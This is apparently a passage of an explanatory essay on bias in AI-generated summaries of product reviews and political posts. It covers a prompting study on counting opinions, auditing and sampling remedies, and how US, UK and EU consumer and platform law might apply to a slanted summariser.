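An outsider could build a copy of the summariser from a similar model and guessed instructions, but this helps only a little in detecting slant. If the copy is slanted, the original may be slanted for the same reason, but a fair copy doesn't show that the original is fair.

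The public pool of reviews may also be incomplete. Operators remove reviews they consider fake or abusive, and outsiders who never see those reviews can't check whether the operator removed more genuine complaints than genuine praise. Personalised summaries are also hard to audit, because an auditor sees only their own version. Finding a pattern would require many users to share the summaries they were shown.

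### Writing fairer summaries

Huang had earlier found political bias in summaries of tweets. To reduce such bias, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, prompted language models to count the positive and negative reviews, then write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from psychology experiments, which found that people reason better about frequencies such as "20 out of 100" than about abstract probabilities.

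The researchers tested this on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly divided, and the others were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. They added the counting instruction to several kinds of prompt. The table gives results for prompts beginning "Let's think step by step", one of the kinds that benefited most. The score measures how far the mix of opinions in the summary departs from the mix in the input, so lower is fairer.

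| Model | Reviews: score without counting | Reviews: change with counting | Tweets: score without counting | Tweets: change with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.8 | −4.1 | 36.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.2 | −4.3 | 32.6 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 28.2 | −0.2 | 35.0 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 | +4.4 | 37.2 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.0 | +1.0 | 38.4 | −5.3 |

Counting improved the fairness score in six of the ten comparisons, by up to about 14 per cent, and worsened it in four. It also improved a different measure, how much a summary under-represents either side, in nine of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 6 per cent.

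About two-thirds of the tweet summaries still failed a simple pass-or-fail measure of bias, with or without counting. Two-thirds of the inputs were lopsided, so this failure rate is what would result if nearly every summary of a lopsided input failed and nearly every summary of a balanced one passed.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did worst. In one example the researchers examined, it described the product without first counting as instructed. All five models are now old. Current models follow instructions much better, so they may benefit more from counting, but they may also need it less.

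Simply asking for fairness did not work well. Adding "be fair with your output" to a basic prompt made GPT-4o's review summaries slightly less fair, moving the score from 28.4 to 29.7 (lower is better). The basic prompt may already have led the model to balance its summaries, but without a target for the proportions.

The fairest summaries came from prompts that gave the model the true numbers instead of asking it to count. Huang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because ordinary users rarely have accurate counts. But an operator can get much more accurate counts. Amazon, for example, already counts the positive and negative comments about each product feature. It could use a separate program to count opinions in the whole pool, check a sample of the program's labels by hand, and give the totals to the language model.

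Counting opinions can reveal omissions only in the categories that are counted. The reviews in this experiment were only positive or negative, so a summary could match their proportions exactly and still not mention that the kettle's lid breaks. The operator also has to find out what people are complaining about.

The operator can also show readers its counts. "70 of 200 reviewers reported a broken lid" leaves much less room for slanting than "some mention problems with the lid", and anyone with the reviews can check it. Govers and colleagues found that displaying percentages on political questions can make people conform to the majority. This is hardly a reason to hide accurate numbers, but it makes wrong ones more harmful. A platform should therefore say "of the 1,000 people who posted" wherever readers might otherwise assume the figures describe the whole city.

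Random sampling prevents the sampler from favouring one side, as long as the sample is large enough. For an evenly divided pool, the margin of error is about 33 percentage points with nine posts, 10 with 100 and 3 with 1,000. An operator could still cheat by drawing samples until it got one it liked. To rule this out, it could publish in advance the number its program uses to generate random choices. Anyone with the pool could then draw the same sample.

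Linking each sentence of a summary to the reviews that support it makes invented or exaggerated claims easy to spot. But it does little to reveal omissions, since a theme that was left out has no sentence to carry a link. A more useful link might lead to a list of the omitted themes, with the number of reviews that mention each. Few readers would open the list, but a journalist who did could warn many others.

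Rare dangers need a separate search, as Malon suggested, and the operator should run it before sampling. Even a random sample of 50 reviews has a 36 per cent chance of missing a complaint that 2 per cent of guests make. A program that searches every review could add a fixed line to the summary whenever, say, five guests independently report serious illness within a year. The line could give the number of reports, the total number of reviews and the hotel's reply. A low threshold would harm hotels whose rivals post fake complaints, and a large hotel would reach any fixed number sooner than an equally safe small one.

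### A shop that hides complaints

None of these remedies will appeal to an operator that benefits from the slant. Suppose a shop publishes all 200 reviews of the kettle but sets its summariser to play down complaints about the lid. Whether this is illegal depends on the country.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a rule on consumer reviews that took effect in October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a template for companies suspected of breaking the rule, reproduces the rule in full. Under the rule, a business may not imply that the reviews on its site represent most or all of those submitted if it is suppressing some because of low ratings or negative sentiment.

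The shop in the example probably doesn't break this rule, even though its summary is misleading, because shoppers can still find the complaints. The draft rule defined suppressed reviews as "not displayed". According to the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, the FTC changed this to "not displayable" so that the rule would cover only reviews that people can't see however they sort or filter them. A shop that deleted the 70 complaints would break the rule even if it summarized the remaining reviews accurately.

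The shop could still be breaking Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. When it issued the rule, the FTC warned that organising reviews in a way that makes negative ones hard to find could breach Section 5. FTC staff give the same warning about sites that list five-star reviews first.

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) apply more closely to summaries. They advise sellers not to boost, organise or edit reviews in ways that "have the effect of distorting" what consumers think of their products. This wording doesn't require an intention to mislead. In one example, a retailer puts a glowing review it has chosen at the top of the page and labels it "the most helpful review". The FTC considers this deceptive because the label suggests that customers voted for the review. A summary headed "Customers say" that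 plays down what more than a third of customers said seems similarly deceptive.

A disclaimer probably wouldn't protect the shop. The FTC once tested advertisements with unusually good testimonials, some with the disclaimer "Results not typical" and some with a stronger warning. Neither adequately reduced the impression that the results were representative. A note that a summary "may not reflect all reviews" seems unlikely to work better.

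How much a company may have to pay depends on whether its practice breaks the rule or only Section 5. Each knowing violation of the rule can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. Before the rule existed, the clothing retailer Fashion Nova agreed in 2022 to pay $4.2 million for suppressing negative reviews. But according to the Federal Register, if a company refuses to settle such a case, the FTC can get money only by going to federal court after a fully litigated administrative decision. Customers can't sue under the rule.

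The practice the rule does cover was common. An FTC investigation of Yotpo, which manages reviews for online shops, found that more than 4,500 of its clients were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, the warning letters of December 2025 were the agency's first public enforcement action under the rule. On 24 November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle several FTC claims, including one that it had suppressed negative reviews.

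The FTC's case against Sitejabber, a review platform that uses AI, may be the most relevant precedent for summaries. Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews* describes the FTC's complaint that Sitejabber artificially inflated companies' average ratings and review counts. These figures are numerical summaries, and the FTC brought the case under Section 5 of the FTC Act. But it is easier to prove that an average is false than that the word "some" in a written summary is misleading.

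British law fits the example better. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has prohibited traders from publishing consumer reviews, or "consumer review information", in a misleading way. The Act defines this information as anything derived from or influenced by consumer reviews, which seems to include an AI summary. Because the Act bans the practice outright, the regulator doesn't have to show that the summary changed anyone's decision to buy.

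The Act also requires publishers to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove misleading review information. A publisher that never checks its summaries could therefore be in breach even if it meant no harm. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. In its guidance, also from April 2025, the regulator expects publishers to assess their risks regularly, and comparing summaries with the reviews would be an obvious way to do so.

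Similarly, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has since May 2022 prohibited traders from misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products. Under a more general provision, a practice can also be misleading because of its overall presentation, even if the information in it is factually correct. This covers the central feature of a slanted summary, although the authorities would have to show that the presentation was likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

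The EU's newer technology laws add little in the shop's case. The AI Act has banned purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, but only if they seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A summary that hid a kettle's weak lid would hardly fall under the ban, but a hotel summary that deliberately hid outbreaks of illness might.

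An auditor who has only the reviews and the summary can be more useful in a consumer law case than in a dispute about intent. The main question under consumer law is whether the summary is likely to mislead shoppers, and the auditor can answer much of that without seeing internal messages.

### A platform that misstates political opinion

Suppose that a large social network tells its users that most people support closing the street when 60 per cent of those who posted oppose it. Consumer law mostly wouldn't apply, because the network isn't using the summary to sell anything. In the United States, the FTC's review rule covers reviews of products, services and businesses. Section 5 might apply if the network had promised neutral summaries, since that would be a claim about its own service, but such a case would be unusual.

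Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law also largely fails to cover such biases. They wrote about AI that edits or explains posts, but most of their argument applies equally to summaries.

Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them. It is unclear whether they must test if the models push opinions in one direction. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased wording is unlikely to count as such a risk, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal, false or discriminatory content that spreads widely.

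The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing" an election, a referendum or how people vote. A summariser meant to inform users falls outside this category even if it sways them. The category would apply if a network intended its summaries to affect a vote, but an investigator would have to prove that intention.

The Act also requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that platforms will usually have to comply, with some exceptions. A platform that writes its own summary of a political debate seems much closer to an exception than one that polishes a user's post. But text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for is exempt, and a label saying only that AI wrote the summary wouldn't reveal a slant.

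The Digital Services Act is more promising. Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that nobody has yet established that biased AI text has such effects, and that it is unclear whether judges would treat it as a systemic risk. They also doubt that the EU will enforce the law effectively against large American companies.

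The law can reasonably be read more broadly. The Digital Services Act refers to "actual or foreseeable" negative effects on civic discourse, so a platform's duty to assess a risk doesn't depend on proof that harm has happened. That wording also doesn't require the content to be false or illegal. The duty covers risks from the design of the platform's own algorithmic systems, which include a summariser.

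The European Commission has already applied the law to an AI feature inside a social network, opening an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform. The investigation focused on illegal material, such as manipulated sexual images, so it doesn't settle whether the law covers lawful but slanted text.

Article 25 of the same law might also cover slanted summaries. It bars platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Lawmakers mainly had in mind tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. A false report of majority opinion at the top of a discussion might fit the article's wording, but applying the article to the content of a text would stretch its purpose.

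The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. The duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the start date for the labelling duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which were also due in August 2026.

The broader reading seems right about the duty to assess risks, so a very large platform that puts AI summaries above political discussions should probably include them in its assessment. But Tsirtsis and colleagues seem right that the law provides no clear remedy. It doesn't define a fair summary or give users a straightforward way to have a misleading one corrected, and most of these duties don't apply to smaller platforms. Evidence that exposure to political persuasion often has small effects also makes it harder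 to call an ordinary slant a systemic risk.

The law may be most useful for obtaining evidence. Approved researchers studying systemic risks can request data that isn't public, and regulators can require a platform to explain how its algorithms work. These powers could reveal the samples and instructions that outsiders usually can't get. But companies don't always cooperate. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

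### Editorial freedom

Some people would object to closing the gap in the law. A newspaper editor who chooses ten letters from a thousand is also summarising opinion, and in a free country no official checks whether the selection is balanced. If the state could punish a network for an unfair political summary, officials would have to decide what counts as fair. That power would be most dangerous when a summary reported that the government was unpopular. Officials could demand equal coverage when their own side was losing and proportional coverage when it was winning.

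This objection carries a lot of weight in American constitutional law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them. It added that a state may not interfere with those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views. The case concerned feeds rather than AI summaries, and some justices wondered whether the same protection would apply if an AI system made the choices. But a summary that an operator writes seems at least as much the operator's own speech as a feed of other people's posts.

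Officials could plausibly misuse a power to judge political balance, and people who trust one administration with it may not trust the next. In February 2025 the FTC, whose leaders the president chooses, opened an inquiry into what it called "tech censorship".

Businesses also raised free-speech objections to the FTC's review rule. Amazon and two trade associations argued that the draft violated the First Amendment by allowing shops to withhold reviews only for the reasons it listed. According to the Federal Register, the FTC responded by clarifying that the list gave only examples. Another association objected that the rule regulated "pure speech" by banning the use of false accusations to get reviews removed. The FTC replied that a business doing this is engaged in commercial speech, because it is trying to promote its product. That reply works for sellers, but it would not justify regulating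 a network's summary of an argument about abortion, because the summary does not promote a product.

Unlike a newspaper editor's selection of letters, a summary often makes a factual claim. "Most users support the plan" is true or false of the people who posted, whereas a page of letters doesn't state what share of readers agreed with each one. This difference has limited legal effect in the United States, where the Supreme Court has held that false statements don't lose constitutional protection merely because they are false. But it suggests a way to regulate summaries without interfering with editorial judgement.

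Under that approach, a platform could summarise political opinion however it liked, but would have to disclose how many posts were in the pool, how it chose the ones it used and whether it aimed for proportional or equal coverage. Independent auditors would then test whether the summaries matched that description. A campaign could still publish "Supporters' comments, chosen by us", and a network could still highlight arguments it found interesting, but neither could present its selection as representative of what its supporters or users think.

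Rules on election polls offer a precedent. Since 1977, French law has required anyone who publishes an election poll to disclose basic facts such as who conducted it, how many people they questioned and when. This lets people judge how far to trust the result without dictating what pollsters report.

Disclosure requirements can also restrict speech. In 2024 an American appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social networks report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court found that this reporting would probably force companies to express opinions on contested subjects. Requiring a platform to state that a summary used nine of 266 posts would be easier to defend, since that is a fact. Requiring it to say whether the summary is "politically neutral" would be closer to what the court blocked.

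Publishing every detail of a summariser would also help people who want to manipulate it. A seller who knew which keywords counted could put them in every fake review. A platform could avoid this by publishing only the size of the pool and the general method, and giving the full instructions to auditors bound by confidentiality.

An audit of this kind can catch a platform that breaks its stated standard, but not one that openly adopts a poor standard. A network could publish a policy, which few users would read, of giving more weight in its summaries to users with many followers. It could then follow that policy exactly and still misstate what most of its users think.
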